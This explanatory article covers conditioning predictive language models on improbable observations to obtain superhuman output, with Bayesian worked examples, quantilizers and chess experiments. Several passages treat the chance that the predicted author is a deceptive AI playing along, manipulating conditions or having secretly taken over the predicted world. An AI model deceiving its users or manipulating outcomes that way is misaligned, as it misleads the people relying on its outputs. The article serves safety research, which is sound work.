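# Conditioning predictive models on improbable observations to obtain superhuman output

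## What it means to condition a predictor

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a document, it estimates how the document is likely to continue, and it can write a continuation by drawing from those estimates piece by piece. A user could therefore try to get work that nobody has done yet by writing the opening of a valuable but nonexistent document, such as a research paper from several decades ahead, and letting the model supply the rest. AI safety researchers developed this idea in 2022 and 2023, hoping to get *superhuman output*, which means work better than any human in the model's training data has produced. They also saw a problem, which is that such documents are improbable and an accurate model will continue one in whatever way its most likely origin implies. The most likely origin of an astonishing paper may be a brilliant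 researcher, but it may also be a novelist, a hoaxer, or another AI system.

### Predicting text

Developers train a language model on a very large collection of text, such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next would have received slightly more probability. This reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is small if the probability was one half and large if it was one in a million. A model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match the real frequencies. A model trained only to assign accurate probabilities to data is a *predictor*.

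Predicting text well takes knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A model that can do long multiplication will predict the remaining digits far better than one that cannot. They also had a predictor complete a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the finished text, David, who has wanted the same job for months, gives her a lukewarm reference. Continuing such a story takes some representation of what each character wants and knows.

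To produce text, one draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text that a user supplies at the start is the prompt, and in the language of probability it acts as a condition. For an opening *x* and a continuation *y*, the rule is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)}$$

*Conditioning* a model means fixing an observation, usually the start of a text, and sampling what the model expects to accompany or follow it. The fixed observation is the *condition*, for example a title, a date and an author's name. The conditional probability *P*(*y* | *x*) is the share of documents beginning with *x* that continue with *y*. Because the formula divides by *P*(*x*), only documents that begin with *x* affect the result, even if they are one in a billion. The procedure therefore doesn't reject an opening for being absurd.

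Conditioning a predictor does not push it toward a good result. Arun Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) gives the example of conditioning on there being a lot of paperclips. This yields someone who buys a lot of paperclips at a store, rather than a machine bent on making as many as possible, because conditioning sorts outcomes by how likely they are and not by how well they serve a goal. That is much of the method's appeal for safety. It also means that if a prompt asks for a great paper, the predictor returns the most likely paper that begins with that prompt, which may be a poor one.

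### Base models and assistants

A language model that has only been trained on a large collection of text is a *base model*. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, as in an exam. The chatbots most people know have also gone through *post-training*, in which developers use examples or rewards to turn a base model into an assistant or problem solver.

Conditioning alone can make a base model act somewhat like a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations, all with a helpful "Assistant", before the user's request. This made a helpful reply the most probable continuation, though the model was still only predicting. Post-training keeps the dialogue format but changes the model itself, making helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less probable.

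*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly published models, shows the usual order of training. Pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts produce the base model. The model then goes through supervised finetuning on example answers, tuning on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. One base model can be trained into quite different products. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after post-training, follows three lines from the same OLMo 3 base: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning directly, without example answers first.

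Whether a post-trained model is still a predictor is an open question. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the fullest statement of the proposal, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe two possibilities. Post-training may only condition the base model on something like "the following replies come from a helpful assistant". Or it may turn the model into something that can't be described as a predictor, in which case their safety arguments no longer apply. Marks and colleagues lean toward the first view. They think post-training refines the character whose lines the model predicts, but say they are unsure how complete that account is.

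### Two requests

Hubinger and colleagues imagine asking a model for a research paper that will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050. The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The condition might be only a title, a name and a date. The hope is to benefit from decades of future research, since a model has to fill in some plausible course of research leading up to the paper to predict it well.

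The other request, from Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), is for an interview with an expert who surpasses all living ones. The prompt opens with a speaker who introduces herself as Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher", and says that an interview follows. The user writes the questions and the model fills in Alice's answers. This opening fits an Alice who is as able and helpful as she says, but Jermyn points out that it also fits an overconfident human who happened to do well on the test questions, or a deceptive AI that is playing along for now.

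### The camera

To reason about such cases, Hubinger and colleagues adapt a scenario from an earlier report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a model predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. They treat a language model as a similar predictor whose "camera" is the process that collected its training text. Things happen in the world, people write about some of them, and part of that writing reaches the internet, where a program scrapes it. Filters then discard some of the scraped text, and a tokenizer splits up the rest. To predict the resulting data accurately, a model needs some account of both the world and the collection process. It can't be conditioned on, or output, anything that could never pass through this camera.

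On this picture, a conditioned model first infers which hidden states of the world would most probably have produced the fixed observation, then predicts further text from those states. The inference can extend to the past. If somebody digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly in the ground yesterday. The inference also depends on what the model already represents. If the condition is that Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he was going home to his family, while a model with the information that he grew up there might infer an earthquake. Whoever writes a condition therefore has to guess what a model with different knowledge will infer from it.

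The useful work is supposed to come from predicting the hidden states. For example, one can condition the model on a researcher starting a project and sample a report from a year later. To predict the report accurately, the model has to predict what the researcher did during that year.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a capable model to represent a writer's surroundings, rather than only one author at a time, because what people write depends on what is going on around them. The model would represent things near the writer in more detail than things farther away. The paper was also published as a series of forum posts, where a reader objected that the backward inference seemed an extremely strong assumption. The reply called it a "conceptual handle" for thinking about how a predictor might work and said trained models were not expected to carry it out literally. Their account of prediction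 is a claim about what a very good predictor's outputs would look like, and experiments on outputs can count for or against it.

### Observations, not facts

In Christiano's vault example, a thief can take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond. A prediction that the camera will show a diamond is then correct even though the vault is empty. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that one can condition only on what the camera shows, not on what is in the vault. They call such a condition an *observation conditional*.

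Both requests therefore look weaker. We can condition only on a text dated 2050 or a text in which somebody called Alice says she is the best researcher in the world, not on either claim being true. Better evidence narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Conditioning on an article having appeared at the web address of the *New York Times* would help more than writing the newspaper's name above it, but the address is also an observation, and somebody could have faked or mislabeled it.

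Jermyn's post shows how easily one can mistake a description of evidence for the evidence itself. To make an incompetent Alice less likely, *Conditioning Generative Models* adds a statement that she has solved 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed every solution. No program has actually checked anything. The prompt only contains a claim that the checks happened, and the same claim would be there if Alice had deceived the researchers and tampered with the programs. Jermyn's remedy is to ask Alice in the interview for some of the proofs and run them through a checker in the real world. Because this check happens outside the predicted text, it establishes that the theorems hold, but it leaves Alice's intentions as uncertain as before.

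Hubinger and colleagues are explicit that the "worlds" a model samples from exist only in its predictions. The model has no access to a real world in which the paper exists, so a generated paper dated 2050 is at best a well-informed guess about 2050.

### Where the proposal came from

The proposal developed through posts on internet forums. Jermyn wrote in response to Hubinger's question about whether further conditions could reveal if a simulated character was deceptive. Jose and Johannes Treutlein each posted a follow-up on 18 July 2022, with Treutlein asking what one should want such a model to learn. Jose credited the strategy to janus, a pseudonymous writer who published the essay "Simulators" that September. In it, janus distinguishes the model, which the essay likens to a law of physics, from the characters and events the model can produce. The same month, James Lucassen and Hubinger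 asked when such a simulation would be worth its risks, and the 2023 paper then brought the arguments together. According to *preface to simulacra and simulators*, a later introduction to janus's ideas, the early work remains valuable because developers still build chatbots on base models, and a chatbot's knowledge of the world comes mostly from the predictive stage of training.

These writers mainly wanted to gain time. They feared that powerful AI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe, and thought a model could produce the results of years of predicted human research in the time it takes to generate a text. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) sketches the procedure. The user writes fake press statements, news articles and research publications from a world that has suddenly agreed to work on alignment together, then adds the title of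 an overview of alignment research from 2020 to 2030. The model writes the overview. Because the model returns only text, a policy victory in the predicted world doesn't help the real one, and a researcher's unwritten skill helps only if someone in that world records it in a manual or a long interview. Jermyn proposed a more ambitious version, in which the model writes a textbook from a world that had banned AI research for two thousand years.

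Hubinger and colleagues set the ceiling at what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, "say e.g. five years". This is a modest sense of "superhuman", since humans could do the work in principle, but the output would still surpass anything in the training data. They stopped there because they wanted the model to predict only humans, and an AI is the likely author of any work that no conceivable group of humans could do.

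### A title without a solution

In the paper's first example, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a post-trained OpenAI model of the time, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and had it pick the most probable token at every step. The continuation began with a statement that, unfortunately, the problem has no single solution, followed by recommendations to define the system's goals and develop a framework with ethical considerations. They consider this a reasonable prediction, because a paper with that title written at the time would most likely discuss what a solution might involve. The example cannot show that a different title would have produced a better answer, since GPT-3.5 presumably could not produce a solution under any title.

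They next put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, after the Alignment Research Center, the organization behind the vault example. The text now contained a claim to present a full solution, followed by an outline of the report. The condition had changed the document's claims, but they could not tell whether it had also drawn out the model's best attempt.

Both samples were first attempts, so they were not picked from several, but one sample per prompt is very little evidence. The model was also post-trained, which may have shaped its style as much as any inference about authors did. Hubinger and colleagues also tried davinci, an OpenAI base model with no post-training. The ARC label did not seem to work with this model, though it, too, seemed to predict that the text under the bare title would fall short of what the title described. An earlier draft of the paper used a future date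 instead of the ARC label. Hubinger and colleagues removed that example after further tests convinced them that the date's effect was not clearly real.

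## How a predictor explains an improbable observation

### Averaging over explanations

Putting "ARC Technical Report" above a title can change the text a predictor generates next, because some writers are much more likely than others to use that label. An *explanation* is a hypothesis about what produced the observed text, such as a research group, a student or a satirist. Several explanations usually fit a document's opening, so the predictor's best estimate of the continuation is an average over them, weighted more heavily toward those that fit better.

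With *h* for an explanation, *x* for the condition and *y* for the continuation, the rule is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, P(y \mid h, x), \qquad P(h \mid x) = \frac{P(h)\, P(x \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\, P(x \mid h')}$$

The *prior*, *P*(*h*), is the probability of an explanation *h* before taking the condition *x* into account. *P*(*x* | *h*) is the probability of the condition if that explanation were true. Multiplying the two gives the explanation's weight. By Bayes' rule, dividing this weight by the sum of all the explanations' weights gives the *posterior*, *P*(*h* | *x*), which is the explanation's probability once the condition is known.

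*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses the same average, with an integral in place of the sum, to explain how a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt. For example, a prompt might contain three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word. The theory says that the model infers a hidden "concept" that the examples share, and that its output is an average over the possible concepts. It assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly, which trained networks do only approximately. The paper also proves that errors shrink as the individual examples get longer, so even the untranslated words help to identify the task.

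Sampling from the averaged probabilities is equivalent to picking one explanation at random, weighted by the posteriors, and writing the text it would produce, so each sample follows a single explanation rather than a blend. If the posterior of a hoaxer is 4%, about one sample in 25 is entirely a hoaxer's text. Someone who always takes the most probable token, as Hubinger and colleagues did with their two titles, may never see a hoaxer's text.

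### Raising the demanded quality

The following example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Suppose every text has a quality score. Humans wrote 99.9% of all texts, and their scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A second source wrote the other 0.1%, and its scores have mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The condition is that a text's score lies above some threshold. Out of a million texts, these pass:

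| Threshold | Human texts | Second-source texts | Second source's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,727 | 977 | 4% |
| 3 | 1,349 | 841 | 38% |
| 4 | 32 | 500 | 94% |

The second source is equally rare in every row. Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 removes about half of its passing texts but leaves only 32 of the 22,727 human ones. A user who asks for quality above 2 will therefore nearly always get a human text, but above 4 the text will nearly always come from the second source.

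At a score *s*, the second bell curve is *e* to the power 4*s* − 8 times as high as the first, so each additional standard deviation of quality multiplies the odds in favor of the second source by *e*⁴, or about 55. Growth this fast soon outweighs the second source's rarity. If that source were a hundred times rarer, its share above a threshold of 4 would fall from 94% to 14%, but its share above 5 would still be 85%.

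The second source doesn't have to be better on average either. If it has the same mean as the humans and twice their standard deviation, it writes more very bad texts and more very good ones. At its original 0.1% of texts, it accounts for under 1% of those above 2, 42% of those above 4 and 96% of those above 5. The result depends on how much of each source's output lies in the tail, the far end of the distribution that the condition selects. A source with a high average and very little spread could have less of its output there than humans do. These figures assume bell curves for convenience, and real tails are hard to learn because they contain so few examples.

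Hubinger and colleagues give a real example in which the likeliest source of exceptional performance changed. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by two exceptional humans. By 2022, it was almost certainly played by a computer program. The condition is the same in both years, and human players did not get worse.

### Improbable and suspicious

A far-fetched explanation can get most of the probability if the alternatives are even more far-fetched. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a full solution to AI alignment appearing within a year. It would be very strange if a hidden schemer had written it, but also if researchers had solved the problem by then, so a good predictor has to compare how improbable the two explanations are.

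An improbable condition is not dangerous merely because it is improbable. Suppose it rains in a town on half of all days, each day independently of the others, and a predictor is conditioned on a full list of which days in a given month were wet. For a 30-day month, any particular list has a probability of one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Yet someone who finds the list in an old newspaper has no reason to be suspicious, because a forger inventing a plausible month would be no more likely to produce that list than the weather was.

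The relevant quantity is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the condition is under one explanation than under another. Writing Bayes' rule for two explanations as odds makes its role plain:

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid x)}{P(h_2 \mid x)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \times \frac{P(x \mid h_1)}{P(x \mid h_2)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It equals one for the weather record, so the odds of forgery don't change, however long the record is.

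Ten coins in a row on a table, all showing heads, suggest that somebody may have arranged them. Fair tosses have a one in 1,024 chance of producing that row, the same as any other specified row, but somebody who lays out coins on purpose is quite likely to choose all heads. If one row in a thousand is arranged, and arrangers choose all heads half the time and otherwise pick another row at random, then seeing ten heads raises the probability that the row was arranged from 0.1% to 34%. Seeing a particular mix of heads and tails, which is just as improbable under fair tossing, lowers that probability from 0.1% to about 0.05%.

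Weather can become suspicious in the same way. A user might specify rain on certain days in certain districts because it would keep some voters at home and elect politicians who favor strict limits on AI. The weather on each day is ordinary, but an agent that could control the weather and wanted that election result would produce such a list more often than chance would. The likelihood ratio between such an agent and chance is therefore no longer one. How probable the predictor should then consider the agent also depends on how plausible it was to begin with.

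Alice in Jermyn's interview may be an honest researcher, an overconfident amateur or a deceptive AI. In one version, *Conditioning Generative Models* adds 132 mathematical theorems and Alice's proofs to the prompt. An overconfident amateur would rarely be able to produce those proofs, but an honest researcher or a deceptive AI could.

Conditioning on an observation that incompetent authors are unlikely to produce raises the probability of every competent author, including unwanted ones. In an invented example, the predictor initially gives 90% to the amateur, 9% to the honest researcher and 1% to the deceptive AI. The proofs have a probability of one in a thousand under the first explanation and one half under each of the others. After conditioning on the proofs, the probabilities are about 2% for the amateur, 88% for the honest researcher and 10% for the deceptive AI. The odds between the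 last two are still nine to one, but a user who runs the interview is now about ten times as likely to be talking to the deceptive AI as before.

The same process can also help the user. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a predictor given unusually good alignment research dated today might infer that the world also differs in unmentioned ways, and that the whole field is further along. Such a world may be moderately improbable, but good research would be unremarkable in it. An explanation of this kind, if available, limits how strange the rest of the prediction has to be.

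### Counting improbability in bits

Very small probabilities are easier to handle as *bits*. An event with a probability of 1 in 2 to the power *k* has an improbability of *k* bits, so the month of weather has 30 bits and the ten heads have 10. When two conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply, so their bits add.

In the two-source example, a quality above 4 has a surprisal of 10.9 bits. It would be 14.9 bits if humans were the only source, and just 1 bit if the second source were the only one, because half of that source's texts pass. The difference, 13.9 bits, is the likelihood ratio in favor of the second source. The prior odds favor humans by about 10 bits, since there are 999 human texts for each text from the second source. The posterior odds therefore favor the second source by about 4 bits, or 16 to 1, which is the 94% in the table. The month of weather has nearly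 three times the total surprisal but does not change the odds.

The number of bits also determines how much sampling it takes to find an event. A *k*-bit event takes about 2 to the power *k* samples on average, which is around 1,900 for a quality above 4. Conditioning on an opening avoids this, because the model can continue any opening at once. Conditioning on quality is harder, because quality belongs to the finished text and no opening guarantees it. Some methods find rare outputs faster than direct sampling does. Dorman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reports one that improves on it by a factor of 10⁸, or about 27 bits. If such a method samples the rare outputs in their true proportions, it finds them faster without changing who probably wrote them.

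### A limit on the damage

A user may want to rule out a bad explanation without knowing much about how it would behave. There is a guarantee of this sort. Let *E* be the condition and let "bad" stand for whatever the user wants to avoid. Then

$$P(\text{bad} \mid E) = \frac{P(\text{bad and } E)}{P(E)} \le \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(E)}$$

The inequality holds because "bad and *E*" can't be more probable than "bad" alone. A *k*-bit condition can therefore multiply the probability of the bad explanation by at most 2 to the power *k*. If that probability starts at one in a million, a 10-bit condition can raise it to at most about one in a thousand. For a 20-bit condition, the limit is slightly above 100%, so it no longer constrains the probability.

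In the two-source example, the upper bound on the second source's share is 4.2%, 46% and 188% at thresholds of 2, 3 and 4. The actual shares are 4%, 38% and 94%. The bound is therefore nearly exact at a threshold of 2 but useless at 4, where it exceeds 100%. Calculating it also requires the prior probability of the bad explanation, and nobody has a good estimate of that for a hidden manipulator.

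Researchers already knew this inequality from work on limiting how hard an AI system pursues a goal. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, announced a design by Jessica Taylor called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if that causes a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions that humans take by how well they serve the goal, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks among those at random. This is the same as conditioning on the action being in that top fraction, so *q* corresponds to *P*(*E*). *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves the matching result, that a quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/*q* times as often as humans do. Similarly, if human actions do hidden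 damage of at most *k* on average, the quantilizer's do at most *k*/*q* on average, provided the score never makes an action look worse than it is.

Carey also ran quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with misleading scores. In one of them, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line, but the score rewards being far to the right. In all three tasks, systems trained to maximize the score did well on it but badly on the real task, where the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, quantilizing did substantially better in a hopping task, with *q* at one in a hundred, but somewhat worse in the other two, so limiting the damage evidently doesn't guarantee an improvement over imitation.

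The guarantee almost disappears for language models. In a forum note, *RyanCarey's Shortform*, RyanCarey (2021) observes that one can model GPT-3 and its relatives as quantilizers, but with *q* equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt, which is tiny. A prompt of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in eight, has a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, and the corresponding factor of 2³⁰⁰ outweighs any plausible prior.

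Most of those 300 bits don't favor the bad explanation, because they come from choices of wording that an honest author and a dishonest one would make equally often. The condition can be split into a part *A* that is evidence about who the author is and a part *B* that isn't, meaning that, given *A*, the wording in *B* is as probable under the bad explanation as it is overall. Learning *B* then doesn't change the posterior, and the limit becomes *P*(bad)/*P*(*A*). If *A* has probability 2⁻⁸ (8 bits), the bad explanation can become at most 256 times as probable, however long the prompt is. It is hard to know which parts of the prompt belong in *B*, since the model may treat a phrase that looks like padding to the user as evidence about the author.

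In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger deliberately assume the worst case, that an AI secretly in control of the predicted world could meet any condition with a probability close to one. If the condition would occur naturally with probability *x*, conditioning on it multiplies the odds that such an AI exists by 1/*x*. They start from this factor to estimate simulation risk, the chance that a manipulator wrote the requested text.

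Jermyn objected in the comments that the AI would first have to guess what the user was going to ask for. If it guesses right with probability *p*, the factor is *p*/*x*, which could be below one, making the condition evidence against manipulation. A user might exploit this by preparing ten equally good conditions and choosing one at random, so that *p* is at most one tenth.

Lucassen doubted that randomizing would help and tested the idea on a small example, in which the user conditions on one of four helpful events, chosen at random, each with a natural probability of one quarter. The events have to be mutually exclusive, or the AI could bring about all four. The AI then matches the user's choice a quarter of the time, which is also how often the chosen event would happen naturally, so the odds of manipulation stay the same. But four exclusive events with a probability of one quarter each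 cover every possibility, so one of them would have happened anyway and the condition gains nothing. If each event has a probability of one eighth instead, the AI still matches a quarter of the time, and the odds of manipulation double. Conditioning on "one of the four happens", which has a probability of one half, also doubles the odds and gives the same benefit. Jermyn concluded that one should use the least specific condition that achieves the goal. Lucassen agreed, but noted that more complicated situations might still offer some benefit without raising the odds of manipulation, and that a proof would be better than a toy example.

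### Conditioning and intervening

When a model is conditioned on a surprising observation, the observation is also evidence about whatever could have led to it. For example, if a prompt says that governments have signed a treaty to pause AI development, conditioning on it also changes what the model predicts about the events that led to the treaty. An intervention would instead add the treaty, leave its causes alone, and continue from there with everything else as it was.

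In a made-up example, 100 of 10,000 equally likely futures contain an AI disaster, and governments respond with a treaty in 50 of those. Another 10 futures contain a treaty without a disaster, and in one more, newspapers report a treaty that doesn't exist. If a treaty were imposed on all 10,000 futures, 1% of them would still contain a disaster. Conditioning on newspaper reports of a treaty keeps only 61 futures, and 50 of them, or 82%, contain a disaster. A user who conditions on these reports to get research from a calm, cooperative world would therefore mostly get research from worlds where an AI disaster has happened.

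The user made the treaty up, so typing the prompt is an intervention in the real world, but the predictor's calculation doesn't account for this. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* has the same mismatch in its setup, where prompts come from one distribution and the model processes them using probabilities it learned from another. Unless the model gives some probability to the text having been invented as a prompt, it will treat an invented news report like a real one and infer the likely causes. Imposing the treaty without that inference would require changing something inside the model or in its training data.

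A user can try to get closer to an intervention by conditioning on more observations, such as reports that no disaster has occurred. In the example, this leaves 11 futures, 10 with a real treaty and one with the false report. The disasters are gone, but the improbability of the combined observations has risen from about 7 bits to about 10, and the false report's share of the cases has risen from less than 2% to 9%.

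Readers of *Conditioning Generative Models* debated the extent of this problem. One commenter accepted that the present world is safe but argued that a future that is very unlikely given that present will tend to get more of its probability from other pasts. In one such past, an AI might have taken over years earlier and be staging odd events for anyone running predictions. Someone asked in reply why that should be more likely, given the observations, than humans happening to do something odd. Neither side estimated the likelihood ratio, which can't be determined from the improbability of the future.

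## How predicting human text can yield better work than any human's

In the examples so far, the predictor produced exceptional work by inferring a better source, such as an able Alice or a chess program, and writing what that source would write. But a model can also outperform everyone in its training data without predicting anyone that good. It can average out the separate errors of many writers, or combine facts that no single person knows. If the data include a label for skill or success, a user can try setting it above the highest value in the data. Hubinger and colleagues also hope that a model can predict the results of years of research that nobody has done. There is good evidence for averaging and combining, mixed evidence for raising labels, and little evidence for predicting years of research.

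### Averaging out errors

Suppose 100 chess players face the same position. Forty find the best move, and the other sixty make six different mistakes, ten players each. A perfect predictor of this group gives the best move a probability of 40%. Sampling from its predictions produces the best move 40% of the time, which is no better than the group. Always taking the most probable move produces the best move every time, even though most of the players missed it. This works because the mistakes are split among six moves, each less common than the best one. If all sixty players had made the same mistake, this method would choose that mistake every time.

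Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable option. Sampling at temperature *τ* raises each probability to the power 1/*τ*, then rescales them to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of the best move in the example rises from 40% to 73%, and at temperatures close to zero that move is almost certain to be chosen.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a perfect predictor needs a lower temperature to beat its sources in a simple setting. They assume *k* experts, each equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given input. If *R*(*f*ᵢ) is the average score of expert *i*, the predictor's average score at temperature 1 is

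$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Without a lower temperature, the predictor's score is an average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best expert. Lowering the temperature far enough lets it do so exactly when its most probable answers score better, on average, than the best expert's answers. The paper calls beating the best expert "transcendence".

To test this, they trained chess models on human games from the website lichess.org. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models read each game as plain text that gave the moves and the result, but they got no ratings, picture of the board or rules. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three strength settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

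At a temperature of 0.001, the models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. They outplayed the people they had learned from only at low temperatures. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits a pattern in weak players, who play sensibly for a while and then make one terrible move that most others at their level would have avoided.

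The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think its data lacked variety. Random errors may explain most of the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The researchers measured how varied players' moves were in common positions and found less variety in the datasets with higher rating caps. This supports their explanation, but the comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

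The two successful models count as superhuman only because the researchers had removed the better players from the data, and many people play well above 1500. The paper warns that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. The effect seems to carry over to language, since lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages.

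None of this involved conditioning on skill, because the models were never given ratings. The idea that each sample follows a single explanation also holds only at temperature 1, so it doesn't apply to low-temperature output. A human player is unlikely to choose the majority's move every time, and a player who did might not resemble anyone in the data.

### Combining what different people know

Voting fails when most people share a misconception. A model can still do well if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If the lawyer wrote nine tenths of the text about law and the cryptographer nine tenths of the text about cryptography, a perfect predictor of their answers, sampled at temperature 1,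 scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%, and beats them both. The proof above ruled this out only because it assumed that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. If both wrote equally about everything, the predictor would score 60%, and if each wrote mostly about the other's field, it would do worse than either.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, prove a general condition for two experts *a* and *b*. With *r* for an expert's score on a question *x* and *g* for the probability that this expert wrote the answer, beating both requires

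$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

The people who are better at answering a question must therefore also tend to be the ones who write about it. Conditioning on a legal question then raises the posterior probability that the writer is a lawyer, so the user gets better answers without asking for anything unusual.

They tested this with invented facts about fictional people and places, so that a model could not already know the answers. Simulated writers each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. When every writer knew a random 20% and made separate mistakes, a model trained on 100 writers answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers'. In another experiment, each writer was a specialist who knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about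 those. With enough specialists, the model answered nearly every question correctly.

One writer might know which town a composer comes from and another which country that town is in, while neither can name the composer's country. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts like these, along with 80,000 examples of two-step facts that some writer knew. On two-step questions that no writer could answer, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names often appear together. Varying the phrasing of the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step (here, the town) raised it to over 60%.

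This improves on every source, but only in a limited way, because the answer follows from two facts already in the data. Some discoveries have this form. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. Their models were also small, so the percentages are more useful for comparing kinds of data than for judging what a large model can combine.

### Turning up a label for skill

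Estimating an author's skill helps a model predict text, even if no one labels that skill, because skill affects what comes next. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examined a model that had learned chess from game records alone. A probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity) could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 much better than a probe on an untrained network could. The paper hypothesizes that this skill estimate influences which move the model picks.

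If so, stating a high skill level ought to produce better moves. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a chess model called Allie that allows a direct test. It learned from 91 million games, each with the two players' ratings at the start. Allie represents a rating *k* as a point on a line between a learned "weak" vector, standing for 500, and a "strong" one, standing for 3000:

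$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

The researchers put several versions of Allie online to play against people. Against opponents rated 2500, with the label matched to the opponent, Allie performed like a player rated 2136. When it always chose the most probable move at a label of 2500, it reached 2260. A version that also searched, trying out possible continuations before each move, reached 2318, and one that searched longest where a human would have thought longest reached 2528. The search used Allie's own predictions of moves and results, so it needed no chess knowledge from elsewhere.

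The model's play therefore fell more than 300 points short of the 2500 label, even though 2500 was within the range of the data. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues report that the versions without search blundered pieces in ways strong players do not. This is probably because strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a model that computes a move in one pass can't fully reproduce the result of that calculation, even with a 2500 label.

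The formula allows labels above any human's rating. At 3500, *γ* is −0.2, and the point lies on the same line past the strong end. But Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested Allie only against players rated between 1000 and 2600, so the labels stayed within the human range. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised a similar label from 700 to 2500 in a newer model and found that the parts of the network that mattered most for a move shifted steadily toward later layers. The label evidently changes how the network computes a move, but both studies stayed within the training range, so they don't show what happens beyond it.

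In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether a low skill label removes a model's knowledge or only changes how the model uses it. They studied Maia-2, which predicts human moves at eleven skill levels, and collected over a million positions where it blundered at the lowest level but found the best move at the highest. Their probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate, and this hardly varied with the skill label. The model still represented a threat when it was imitating a beginner who would overlook it.

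Next, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a move. The share of best moves rose from 14% to 83% in the lowest band, but only from 89% to 91% in the highest. The correct answers in this retraining were moves that the model already chose at its highest level, so the experiment could only recover ability the model already had. A condition that implies a mediocre author can hide a great deal of ability, and changing it can bring that ability back, but someone who wants superhuman output gains little from this once the condition already implies a strong author.

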